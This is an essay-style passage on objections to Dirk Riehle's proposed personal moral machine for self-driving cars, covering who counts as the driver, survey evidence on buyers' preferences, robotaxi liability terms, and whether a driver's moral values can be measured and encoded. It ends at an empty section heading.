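# Objections to a Personal Moral Machine for Self-Driving Cars

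## What a personal moral machine for driving is

A personal moral machine is a proposed device that would hold a driver's moral values and apply them when a self-driving car cannot avoid hurting someone. The software researcher Dirk Riehle suggested the idea on his blog, using the example of a self-driving car that, after something goes wrong, can run over an old lady, run over three children, or kill the person inside. Riehle is concerned with who gets to choose, while most people who write about such cases ask which outcome is right. He thinks the driver has to choose, even if the driver is asleep at the time.

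In *The Argument Against a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, Riehle defines a personal moral machine as "a machine that encodes the driver's moral value system" and can then "make decisions on their behalf that accurately reflect their moral values". Despite the post's title, Riehle supports the idea, and he explains why carmakers turned it down.

This definition has three conditions, and each can fail separately. There has to be a driver, the driver has to have moral values that somebody can find out and encode accurately, and the machine has to decide on the driver's behalf. Deciding on the driver's behalf means more than doing what the driver would have wanted. A coin toss might produce the swerve the driver would have wanted, but nobody would say the coin had acted on the driver's behalf.

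### Riehle's argument

Riehle published this post and its companion early in 2019. Riehle's blog lists both after a New Year greeting and before *The Footbridge From Ghost in the Shell* (2019), a post of 3 March, and Riehle, in *Don't blame the AI; it's on you*, looks back on them as seven years old. The thought behind them is older. In October 2015 Riehle, in *Should cars be programmed to make life or death decisions?*, complained that commentators kept asking for one universal answer, so that everyone could predict whom a car would kill. He did not see how a society's values could settle "such a highly personal decision for the driver", or how a carmaker could settle it in software. His own suggestion was loose: ask the new owner for a preference, then add some randomness to the car's behaviour. By 2019 he had dropped the randomness, and the machine was to reproduce its owner's behaviour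 faithfully. (A pedestrian would still be unable to predict what an oncoming car would do, since she would not know whose values it carried.)

Replying to a comment by a reader named Andreas Gohr under the 2015 post, Riehle insisted that a human must stand at the end of every chain of responsibility, and that people cannot delegate responsibility for life-and-death decisions to machines. Gohr objected that they have to. He argued that the machine must decide "because there is no one else to do it in that split second", and that people should discuss beforehand what it should decide. He thought a single instruction to save life might be enough, even though a machine following it would sometimes kill people, as human drivers do.

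Gohr is right about the timing, and the proposal of 2019 in effect grants him the point. It splits the decision in two: the driver supplies the values in advance, and the machine applies them in the moment. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a car cannot avoid killing someone, the choice of victim must remain a person's choice, and that person is the driver.
2. The driver of a self-driving car may be asleep, and even an alert one may have no time to choose.
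3. So something other than the driver has to make the choice at the moment of the crash.
4. A choice still belongs to the driver if the machine that makes it accurately carries the driver's values.
5. So the car needs a machine that carries the driver's values.

Riehle says most of this outright, but he gives little argument for the fourth step, even though a good deal depends on it. If a choice can stop being mine when a machine makes it, even a perfect copy of my values will not keep it mine.

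The first step also makes two claims, that a person should choose and that this person should be the driver. The second claim needs its own defence, because if engineers or members of a parliament fix a rule beforehand, a person has still chosen. Gohr's demand for prior discussion fits that arrangement at least as well as it fits Riehle's. Riehle gives two reasons for leaving the choice to the driver. He thinks the decision is too personal for anyone else to make. He also has "a strong aversion" to letting people escape responsibility for what they do, and the companion post, *The Argument For a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, treats starting a car and letting it take over as something a person does.

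Riehle imagines a man who says after a crash that the autonomous driving unit, not he, ran over the old lady. He wants the machine to take away that excuse by carrying the man's own values. He also expected carmakers to like the plan because it might spare them lawsuits from people their cars had hurt. They rejected it every time, saying customers would never buy a car that made them answer such a question. He has since sketched a version for robotaxis, self-driving cars run by a company that sells rides, in which passengers would carry their values on a phone. He writes that the machine is about as ambitious as a research project can get, and the companion post ends with "Not sure it can be done".

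### Which cars, and which situations

Whether anyone can sleep at the wheel depends on how much of the driving the car does. This is usually measured on the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale, which, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) explains, runs from 0, where the driver performs every task, to high (4) and full (5) automation. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with speed, steering or both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when it signals. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over as long as it stays within set conditions, such as a particular district or good weather, and a level 5 car wouldn't need this anywhere. Riehle's sleeping driver therefore belongs at levels 4 and 5. At lower levels, a driver who falls asleep has already done something wrong, so it is less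 puzzling whom to blame.

A dilemma, in this debate, is a traffic situation in which every available manoeuvre harms or risks harming someone. Such cases come from the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment about a runaway trolley and the people in its way. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) borrow three standard versions from earlier survey research. In the first, the car can stay on course and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill one passer-by. In the second, it can kill one pedestrian or its own passenger, and in the third, several pedestrians or its own passenger. Riehle's case combines these choices, since the driver has to weigh his own life against other people's and the old lady's life against the children's.

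The Moral Machine experiment, a well-known online survey from the MIT Media Lab, has nearly the same name as Riehle's machine but a different purpose. According to We Robot's announcement of *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* (2019), a conference paper by Abby Everett Jaques, users see a self-driving car that is about to crash and pick one of two outcomes, which differ in how many people die, whether they are pedestrians or passengers, how old they are and what social position they hold. Data on these choices is meant to inform the programming of autonomous vehicles. The survey pools many people's answers to find guidelines for cars in general, while a personal moral machine would apply one driver's answers to that driver's car. The two could use the same questions, but Riehle's 2015 complaint that a societal consensus should not make this decision for the driver applies directly to the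 MIT project.

### Related proposals

The philosopher Jason Millar wanted to put the choice in the user's hands before Riehle did. He described some technologies as moral proxies. In medicine, a proxy is a person who makes decisions for a patient who cannot make them, and Millar extends the notion to devices. A car that swerves because of a setting is the proxy of whoever chose the setting, whether the manufacturer's engineers or the owner. In the abstract of an early paper, reproduced in We Robot's *Jason Millar on Proxy Prudence*, he argues that asking only what caused a harm is a poor way to assign responsibility for partly autonomous robots. He proposes also looking at the relationship between designer, device and user, and asking for whom a robot may legitimately act. This gives an account of how a machine's choice could belong to a person, which is part of what Riehle's fourth step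 lacks, but it does not show that the account is correct.

David Tuffley proposed a similar design to deal with liability. His 2014 article in The Conversation, *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners*, argues that if a carmaker programs a car to do the least harm and the car kills someone, the company has chosen a victim and may have to pay. Tuffley would instead let owners choose from a list of policies he takes from the philosopher Patrick Lin: count everyone equally, give priority to some groups such as children, put the owner's own life first, or minimize property damage or legal liability. He calls the area a legal minefield and concedes that a court could fault the maker for offering the choice at all. He ends with an argument similar to Riehle's, that if tools are extensions of the people who use them, those people are responsible for what follows.

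The most detailed version is the ethical knob, an imagined control with three modes, proposed by Contissa and colleagues, three legal scholars at the University of Bologna. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others. In egoistic mode, it always does the reverse. In impartial mode, it counts all lives equally and minimises the number of deaths, breaking ties with a default or a random choice. The passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board. A finer version replaces the three modes with a sliding weight, which lets the car take probabilities into account.

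In Riehle's own case, the knob captures much less of the driver's values than his machine would. An altruistic setting kills the passenger. An impartial setting spares the three children and leaves a tie between the old lady and the passenger. An egoistic setting spares the passenger but does not determine whether the car hits the children or the old lady. Contissa and colleagues hold that the car should minimise deaths when the passenger's life is not at stake, so presumably it would hit the old lady. A driver who thought it worse to kill her than to kill the children could not express that view with the knob. Riehle's machine would have to respect it, because his definition covers the driver's whole value system.

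The literature sorts designs like these by who fixes the rule:

- A personal ethics setting is a rule for unavoidable harm that each user chooses for his or her own car.
- A mandatory ethics setting is one rule for unavoidable harm that the state fixes for all cars.
- No ethics setting means that the car has no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

The knob, Tuffley's adjustable ethics and Riehle's machine are all personal ethics settings, though Riehle's machine is a very demanding form. Many of the arguments about personal ethics settings therefore apply to it too. But an objection to the knob's three crude modes may not apply to a machine that encodes more, and a defence of the knob may depend on its simplicity.

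### The case from personal autonomy

Millar gives the fullest argument for letting the driver choose. His *An ethical dilemma*, published by Robohub in 2014, describes what he calls the tunnel problem. You are in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, close to the entrance of a tunnel. A child runs out, trips, and falls in the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

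Millar's first claim is that the tunnel problem has no obviously correct answer. A designer who programs one answer into every car acts as if there were one, but can only choose arbitrarily. His second claim is that for the person in the car this is an end-of-life decision. Medical ethics has a settled view that patients make such decisions themselves, such as whether to have chemotherapy for cancer or accept resuscitation when dying. Doctors who impose their own answer commit paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice about his or her own life. Millar sees nothing in the tunnel problem that would justify treating drivers differently. Designers' technical skill in building the car gives them no authority over a stranger's deepest moral commitments.

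He wants designers to ask drivers only about choices serious enough to warrant it. Doctors do not seek consent for every small step, and asking every driver about every conceivable crash would delay a technology that may save many lives. Asking only about serious choices is a more modest goal than fully encoding a driver's values, and probably easier to achieve.

A 2020 report by fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission lists autonomy among eight principles for automated vehicles. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) identifies three senses of the word in that report: control over driving decisions such as swerving and speeding, freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and a say in public decisions about transport. Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that the first sense favours cars that leave some of the driving to a human, while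 important benefits of the second come only with full automation. A personal moral machine seems to offer both, because the passenger could sleep while the morally important decision still followed his or her values. The third sense counts against such a machine, because citizens also exercise autonomy when they debate and adopt a common rule.

The medical comparison works best for a driver who wants to give up her own life. Millar imagines a very old driver who would always sacrifice herself to save a child, and a car that prevented this would override a choice that seems to be hers. The comparison is weaker for a driver who wants the car to hit the child, since a patient who declines chemotherapy bears the result alone. It barely applies to the choice between the old lady and the three children, where the driver's own life is not at risk. For that case, Riehle has to rely on the claim that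 the driver should answer for what the car does because she set it in motion.

### The objections

Critics have attacked nearly every part of the proposal. The main objections are these:

- A self-driving car may have no driver in the relevant sense, and the people inside may not want the choice.
- Nobody may be able to measure a person's moral values well enough to encode them.
- Values, however exact, do not tell a car with uncertain information how to steer and brake.
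- Drivers disagree with one another, and settings that suit each of them may make the roads worse for all.
- People outside the car never agreed to its setting, and the law may forbid some of the settings that drivers would choose.
- Choosing a setting in advance may not make a driver morally responsible for a particular death.
- Courts may go on holding carmakers liable whatever the driver has chosen.

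## Who counts as the driver, and whether drivers want the choice

The carmakers who turned Riehle down predicted that nobody would buy a car that asks whom to kill. They also predicted, as Riehle tells it, that consumers would want to believe the machine is responsible. Each prediction could be right or wrong independently, since someone could hate the question and still accept the blame for what the car did.

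Even if both predictions are right, they don't show that Riehle is wrong about who ought to choose. He wanted to take an excuse away from drivers, and we would expect people who like the excuse not to pay to give it up. Their reluctance is a bigger problem for Millar's argument, which rests on respect for a person's own decisions about her life and death. A patient can ask her doctor to decide for her, and a driver who would rather not think about the child in the tunnel has made a similar request. A designer who forces her to answer a questionnaire overrides that request.

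### What buyers in the UK and Japan said

Two online surveys come closest to testing the carmakers' prediction. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in the UK in April and May 2021 and people in Japan the following winter. They recruited through websites that pay people for small tasks. After excluding anyone who failed an attention check, they had 186 British and 346 Japanese respondents.

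Respondents imagined that in ten years driverless cars would cost the same as ordinary ones but be safer, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to buy one. They then read about three programs, which would always save the pedestrians, the occupants, or the greater number. They picked the program they would want in their own car, or a random choice between occupants and pedestrians. Later they rated how likely they would be to buy a driverless car if every one had to run the same program, giving a rating for each of the three. The table counts a rating above 4 as "likely".

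| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Would pick "save the most" for own car | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Would pick "save the pedestrians" | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Would pick "save the occupants" | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Likely to buy, program not specified | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy if all cars save occupants (UK) or pedestrians (Japan) | 47% | 60% |
| Not likely to buy under any of the three | 23.1% | 21.1% |

All three mandates made people in both countries less willing to buy a driverless car. Takaguchi and colleagues call this a utility paradox, because a rule that saves the most lives in each crash could lead to more deaths overall by keeping some people in ordinary cars, which crash more. They conclude that a personal ethics setting would probably get the most people into driverless cars. They also raise the possibility of starting with personal settings and switching to a mandate once most human-driven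 cars are gone, which makes the setting look more like a sales incentive than something owed to the driver.

The surveys don't firmly support that conclusion. No question asked how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. The 74 and 82 percent figures are for a car with an unspecified program. The better evidence is that about 77 percent in the UK and 79 percent in Japan would buy a car under at least one of the three mandates, so a car offering all three settings might attract all of these people. But that assumes being asked to choose deters nobody, which the carmakers dispute. It also assumes that someone who would buy a car if every car had to save pedestrians would still buy one if her neighbour's car saved its occupants.

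The surveys provide no evidence on the carmakers' other prediction, that people prefer to hold the machine responsible, because respondents were told to ignore any concerns about liability. Takaguchi and colleagues also warn that their samples may not represent the public and that people may not buy what they say they would.

They did find that people care which program they get. In a final exercise respondents chose between pairs of cars that differed in program and in price, at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000 (with equivalents in yen). The model behind the analysis puts a money value on each program and adds it to the difference in price:

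ΔU(A, B) = (Price of B − Price of A) + (Program of A − Program of B)

The larger this sum, the more likely a person is to choose car A. For the British sample, moving from "save the most" to "save the pedestrians" was equivalent to a price rise of £10,700, and moving to "save the occupants" was equivalent to a rise of £3,170. For the Japanese sample, the move to "save the pedestrians" was equivalent to a price cut of £4,180, and the move to "save the occupants" to a rise of £6,470. These sums need some caution because respondents didn't actually have to pay them. The £10,700 is also larger than the £8,000 gap between the cheapest and most expensive cars on offer, and the model estimates that 25 British respondents would pay up to £40,000 extra to avoid a car that saves pedestrians.

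### Wanting a say and giving an answer

Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, mentions a smaller poll in which 44 percent of respondents preferred a personalized ethics setting and only 12 percent thought the manufacturer should fix the standard. Lin rejects adjustable ethics, but presents these figures as a reason someone might give for it.

The figures match those in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), a report on a reader poll about Millar's tunnel problem. The poll had a little over 110 self-selected respondents, 93 of them men. Millar, who had argued for the driver's choice on the same site a couple of weeks before, helped to run it. Lin also leaves out the 33 percent who wanted lawmakers to decide. Together with the 12 percent who chose manufacturers, about as many people wanted somebody else to decide as wanted the passenger to. The poll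 asked who should determine how the car responds, which is slightly different from asking people whether they want a setting in their own car.

Its more useful result is that 48 percent of readers found it easy to decide whether the car in the tunnel should kill the child or kill them, while only 24 percent found it difficult. The decision was easy for 47 percent of those who would kill the child and about 51 percent of those who would die. Readers favoured driving straight on, which would kill the child, by 64 to 36, and Robohub took this split as a sign that there was no consensus. Few people in the UK and Japan avoided the choice either. By subtraction, 7 or 8 percent of the British respondents and about 3 percent of the Japanese wanted the car to pick at random.

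In another reader poll, however, Robohub reported that participants preferred random chance to an informed decision when a car had to crash into a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. This may be because they had to choose between two strangers based on who wore a helmet, while the tunnel problem is about whether they would die for a child. If so, people are more willing to say what they would do with their own lives than to say which stranger should die. Riehle's machine needs both kinds of answer, and the case of the old lady and the three children is much closer to the motorcyclist poll.

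An anonymous poll also puts little pressure on the people answering it. A personal moral machine would need an answer from every driver, including those who never wanted the option, and would keep it on file until a car used it. Someone who wants a say mainly to keep the decision from a carmaker can still leave the questionnaire blank.

### An owner, a borrower, a family

Even if a buyer wants the choice and answers, Riehle's definition still requires a driver. The driver is easiest to identify in the case he had in mind, where the owner is asleep in her own car. She bought it, gave it her values, started the trip and is the only person inside. She isn't driving in any ordinary sense, so one of those earlier acts must make her the driver. For Riehle, it is starting the car. As long as one person has done all of these things, it doesn't matter which of them counts.

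Who counts as the driver matters once the owner lends her car to a neighbour. If she has set it to sacrifice its occupant for a child, and the car keeps her values, it will kill the neighbour in such a crash for a conviction he may not share. Millar's medical comparison doesn't justify this, because the life she gives up is someone else's. If the neighbour survives some other crash, he can also blame her setting, which is the excuse Riehle wants to abolish. So the borrower has to count as the driver, and the car has to collect his values before it moves. Encoding a whole value system could take some time, which is a lot to ask of someone borrowing a car for a single errand.

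A family is a harder case because several people have a fair claim at once. A mother might want the car to hit a wall rather than a child in the road. The father might agree when he is alone, but not when their sixteen-year-old daughter is in the back seat. Nobody has asked the daughter. If whoever starts the car is the driver, her survival may depend on which parent takes her to school. If the car averages the parents' values, it follows a compromise that doesn't accurately reflect anyone's values.

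The father's shift is common. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a young relative who would often be a passenger, the share choosing "save the occupants" rose to 57 percent in the UK and 40.2 percent in Japan. When respondents imagined the relative as a pedestrian, the share choosing "save the pedestrians" rose to 50 percent in the UK and 74.3 percent in Japan. A sufficiently detailed machine could allow for this, since wanting to protect one's daughter is a value like any other, but the added detail wouldn't settle which parent's values the car should follow.

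### Robotaxis in late 2026

The people in a robotaxi did not buy the car or set it up, and have only booked a ride. By late 2026 this was an ordinary way to travel in some cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). It had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities by December, when Uber and the Hyundai-backed company Motional removed the human supervisors from their cars in Las Vegas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. In California alone, Waymo completed a state record of 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

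Apollo Go, which the technology company Baidu owns, is the largest operator in China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. By October it had a presence in 30 cities, as 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, an article on Baidu's quarterly results. That count seems to include cities where it is still testing, such as London.

Britain is further behind. Wayve (2026), a British self-driving company, launched rides with Uber in London in September, but each car still has a human safety driver, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Waymo had hoped to open a full London service by the same month, but Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that it now isn't expected to do so until 2027. The article also reports that California banned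 Waymo from its freeways on 11 November after several incidents, including one in which three of its cars entered a construction zone, and that Waymo then suspended freeway rides across the country.

It is unclear who the driver is on such a trip, and lawmakers have begun to write new legal categories to replace the word. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* lists eight cities where teenagers from 13 to 17 can ride alone on an account that a parent has linked to their own. They can bring guests aged 13 or over, with up to four people in the car. The obvious candidate for the driver is the passenger who booked, which could mean that a thirteen-year-old's values determine whom the car hits. If the parent counts as the driver instead, someone at home decides whether other people's children should die to save a pedestrian.

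Hubbard reports that Waymo's robotaxis had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of the miles they drove in California from July to September. An empty car can still face the dilemma of the old lady and the three children, with no passenger whose values could decide it. So even if a city let every passenger bring a personal setting, the company or the state would have to set a rule for the empty miles.

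### Riehle's robotaxi argument

Riehle thinks robotaxis help his case. A friend had pointed out to him that people would soon stop owning cars and just hop into the next free taxi, which would make the choice of victim the taxi company's problem. Riehle then reasons as follows:

1. The operator has a contract with its passengers and none with the old lady or the children.
2. It can use that contract to limit what it owes when a passenger dies.
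3. So a passenger's death costs it less than a pedestrian's, and an operator that watches its costs will prefer to sacrifice the passenger.
4. Passengers will not accept this and will demand to make the decision themselves.
5. So they will need to carry their moral values on a phone or similar device that the taxi can read.

The first premise is true. Waymo's (2023) terms, for instance, bind everyone who uses the service, including a guest on somebody else's booking, but pedestrians have not agreed to any terms.

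American contracts give the second premise some support. Riders who take a Motional car through Uber accept Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, whose full heading lists limitation of liability, assumption of risk, indemnity and arbitration. *Any liability on behalf of the service is only limited to* (levijneuwirth, 2023), a user's contribution to a site that annotates terms of service, quotes a Waymo clause that caps the company's total liability at whatever the user paid. Read literally, the clause would limit Waymo's liability for a death on a twenty-dollar ride to twenty dollars. The clause may have changed since 2023, and the cap may not be enforceable, because American courts refuse to uphold some waivers and the rules differ from state to state.

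Arbitration clauses, which send a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, seem easier to enforce. Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* apply one to accidents that cause injury or death, and Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, written for plaintiffs' lawyers, accepts that Waymo's is enforceable against account holders. Arbitration may well make a passenger's claim less expensive for the company, but an arbitrator can still award damages for a death, so arbitration falls short of the limit Riehle has in mind.

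In Britain the second premise mostly fails. Under section 65 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a trader cannot use a consumer contract or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. A person who agreed to such a term, or knew of it, has not accepted the risk just for that reason, so clicking "I agree" doesn't help the operator. Ireland goes further. Section 132 of its *Consumer Rights Act 2022* makes a term unfair in every case if it excludes or limits a trader's liability for a consumer's death or injury arising from the trader's act or omission, with no mention of negligence.

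The British rule leaves a gap in theory, because negligence roughly means a failure to take reasonable care. An operator could say that its car had to kill someone and took all the care it could. But if that defence worked, the operator would not need a waiver, and it would presumably try the same defence against the pedestrian's family. It would also struggle to show that it took reasonable care if its policy was to kill customers because their deaths cost it less.

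Even if some operator does owe less compensation for killing a passenger than for killing someone outside the car, the third premise still treats compensation as the main cost of a death. A robotaxi company also depends on regulators' permission and people's willingness to ride. California took Waymo off its freeways after cars drove into a construction zone, and a leaked policy of sacrificing passengers would probably hurt a company at least as much. Uber's customers in Las Vegas can already insist on a human driver. Companies that sell rides or cars have a strong commercial reason to protect the people who pay them, since, as Takaguchi and colleagues note, Americans in an earlier survey approved of cars that save the most lives but were reluctant to buy one.

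Frightened passengers might also ask for a promise or a law that no car may treat its passengers' lives as worth less than anyone else's, instead of asking for Riehle's device. That would protect all of them without anyone having to answer questions. The carmakers' objection applies here too, because if people won't answer the question in order to own a car, it's not obvious why they would for a ten-minute ride, although they would only have to do it once and their phone would store the answer. In a comment on Riehle's post, a reader named Martin Stein suggested something milder, a pedal that makes the car drive more aggressively, which could later become a slider in the passenger's profile. People would probably use that, but it sets the car's driving style without specifying whom to hit.

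The robotaxi argument also no longer rests on Riehle's original reason, that drivers should answer for what they set in motion. A taxi passenger sets very little in motion, and few people would blame the passenger in an ordinary taxi if the driver ran someone over. In the new argument, the passenger wants the device to protect her from the company. It would need only one instruction for that, not to kill her to save money, and none of her other moral values. If the car has to choose between the old lady and the children and she is in no danger herself, the argument gives her no reason to want a say.

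## Whether a driver's values can be measured and encoded

Suppose a car has one owner, who rides alone and will answer any question the machine asks. Riehle's definition still requires the machine's decisions to "accurately reflect" her moral values. Researchers have built mathematical models of individual people's moral choices, which predict most choices correctly but still get a worrying number wrong. Whether that is accurate enough depends partly on what the machine is supposed to represent.

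### Four things the machine could match

In a version of Riehle's case, a driver called Anna has three children in front of her car, an old lady to the left, and a wall to the right that would kill Anna if she hit it. On a questionnaire, Anna answers that the car should hit the wall. If she were driving, she would probably swerve away from both the children and the wall without thinking, and hit the old lady. When a friend asks for her general principle, she says that a car should brake and stay in its lane whoever is ahead, which would kill the children.

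Then she thinks about it for a week. She decides that she can't give up her life because she is raising a son alone, and that a rule about lanes can't justify three deaths. So she chooses to hit the old lady, as she would have by reflex, but now she has a reason. If the old lady and the children swapped places, she would probably hit the children by reflex, but her reasons would still lead her to hit the old lady.

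| What the machine should match | Who dies in Anna's case | How to test the machine |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | Anna | Hold back some of her answers and see whether it predicts them |
| What she would do at the wheel | The old lady | Compare its choices with her driving in a simulator |
| Her general principles | The children | Check its choices against her stated rule in many cases |
| What she would endorse on reflection | The old lady | Show her its choices, give her time, and ask if she stands by them |

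A machine could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Riehle's own writing supports two of them. He wanted the machine to reproduce its owner's behaviour, which suggests the simulator. But his definition mentions moral values, and a panicked swerve expresses very few of those. His aim of making drivers answer for their cars fits reflection best, because it is easier to hold Anna to a choice she has examined and accepted.

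Most of the research records only what people say, usually about what somebody else should do. Such answers are cheap to collect, and a carmaker would probably collect them first too.

### From answers to weights

The usual method is preference elicitation, which means inferring what a person values from her answers to a series of choices. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers list the features that might matter, such as how many people would die, how old they are, and whether they are inside the car.
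2. They show the driver two outcomes that differ in some of these features and ask which she prefers. They repeat this with many other pairs.
3. They assume that she attaches a weight to each feature, and that an outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
4. They assume that the further apart two scores are, the more likely she is to choose the outcome with the higher one.
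5. A computer searches for the weights that would make her actual answers most probable.
6. Those weights then predict her choice between outcomes she has never seen.

The fourth step needs a formula that turns a gap between scores into a probability. The common choice is the logistic function, and its use for paired choices goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences between outcomes A and B on each feature, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the driver's weights, then

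log [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and larger positive numbers mean she is more likely to choose A.

A driver's measured values can depend heavily on a few answers. In an invented example, a driver sees ten dilemmas in which the two groups differ only in size, and she spares the larger group in eight. Her weight for sparing the larger group is the log-odds of that choice, log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A week later she answers ten more and spares the larger group in six, so the weight falls to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, less than a third of what it was. A drop that large could let another feature, such as who was crossing lawfully, decide a case that group size had decided the week before.

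Her values may not have changed, because ten answers are too few to distinguish a change in values from chance. Someone who always has a 70 percent chance of sparing the larger group would do so eight or more times out of ten in about 38 percent of sessions, and six or fewer times in about 35 percent.

The weights are also easy to misread. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out that a 0.9 probability of preferring a young patient to an old one doesn't mean the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. The probability measures how often people choose one over the other. A driver who spared the larger group ten times out of ten would have infinite log-odds, but that doesn't mean she would accept any sacrifice to save one more person.

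It is also unclear how a car should act on a probability. If Anna spares the larger group 80 percent of the time, a car that always spares it is more consistent than she is. A car that spares it in 80 percent of crashes copies her inconsistency along with her values, and the people it kills in the other 20 percent may die only because she was tired when she filled in the form. Riehle's definition doesn't settle which of these cars reflects her accurately.

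### Borrowing from other people's answers

Few drivers would sit through hundreds of dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 1,303,778 people who had used the Moral Machine website, with about 14 answers per person. The models work much like Bradley-Terry but use the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. Each has 23 features, so a typical person gave fewer answers than there were weights to estimate.

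They concede that 14 answers may be too few for a truly accurate model of one voter, and that some users may not have thought hard about the dilemmas. They expect much of this noise to cancel out because their system averages everyone's weights into a single model for society. A personal moral machine can't rely on averaging because it models only its owner, so other people's errors can't offset the owner's.

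Their simulations measured how often the fitted models of 20 invented voters, taken together, picked the same winner from five options as the voters' true weights would have. They did so 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons from each voter, and 92.4 percent of the time with 100. These figures don't show how often a model predicted what one voter would choose. A related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh is more encouraging for Riehle. Many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted individual choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. The participants were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the subject well.

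*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to estimate a person's values from fewer answers. The model describes the characters in each dilemma by general features, such as "old", "female" or "doctor", and gives each person a set of weights for those features. It assumes that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, vary around a group average. It estimates the average, the amount of variation and each person's weights together, so the group's answers help to estimate weights that a person's own answers leave unclear. The model can also detect that two weights tend to go together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care about pregnant women too, an answer about infants helps to estimate both weights.

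To test this, they trained the model on each person's first eight answers to 13 dilemmas and had it predict the other five. Predictions improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, while those of a model that treated each person in isolation did not. The full model also did better than one that gave everybody the same weights. This supports the case for a personal machine, because it means that individual differences show up even in eight answers.

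The borrowing has a price, which the invented driver can illustrate. Suppose the average weight for sparing the larger group is 1.5 among people in her country, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her second ten answers gave 0.41. A simplified version of the calculation takes an average of the two figures, giving more influence to whichever is less uncertain:

(0.41/0.42 + 1.5/0.25) ÷ (1/0.42 + 1/0.25) ≈ 1.09

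Here 0.42 is the variance of the estimate from her answers and 0.25 is the variance within the group. The machine's estimate ends up closer to her compatriots' values than to her own answers. This correction is sensible for most people, but it distorts the values of a driver with unusual convictions, who has the most to gain from a machine of her own. Riehle wanted to keep society's values out of the driver's decision, but with this method they partly determine it whenever the driver hasn't answered enough questions. Their influence weakens as she answers more, but that means returning to the long questionnaire.

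### Asking the same question twice

More answers help only if they come from settled views. The most careful test of whether moral views are settled is about medicine. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable. The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

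Stability here is the share of times a person picked the patient she picked more often when shown the same pair repeatedly, so the lowest possible score is 50 percent. In the larger study, patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had waited. Stability was at least 99 percent for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but averaged between 86 and 88 percent for the three that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

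Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2 percent of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were less stable when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of the changes came in close decisions. In the driving data, Kim and colleagues similarly found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas in which the model gave them nearly even odds of choosing either option.

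Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on an average of 79.6 percent of pairs, compared with 73.4 percent for models of two different people. If driving were similar, a model of Anna built on Monday would match a model of her built on Friday only slightly better than it matched a model of a stranger.

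That comparison is a little unfair to Anna. When the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, two models of the same simulated person agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. So more than half of the disagreement between two models of a real person could come from the fitting rather than from the person. The models of the same person were also noisier, because each used only one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. People's agreement with themselves probably exceeds their agreement with others by more than six points.

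The participants in these studies were not deciding about cars and did not have to live with the results of their choices. Boerstler and colleagues warn that their samples were small, mostly American, and unlikely to generalise, and that other moral choices, including those about autonomous vehicles, might give very different results. But they also cite earlier research on trolley-style dilemmas, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their answers about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. Such changes are therefore probably not limited to decisions about kidneys.

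### When people don't think in weights

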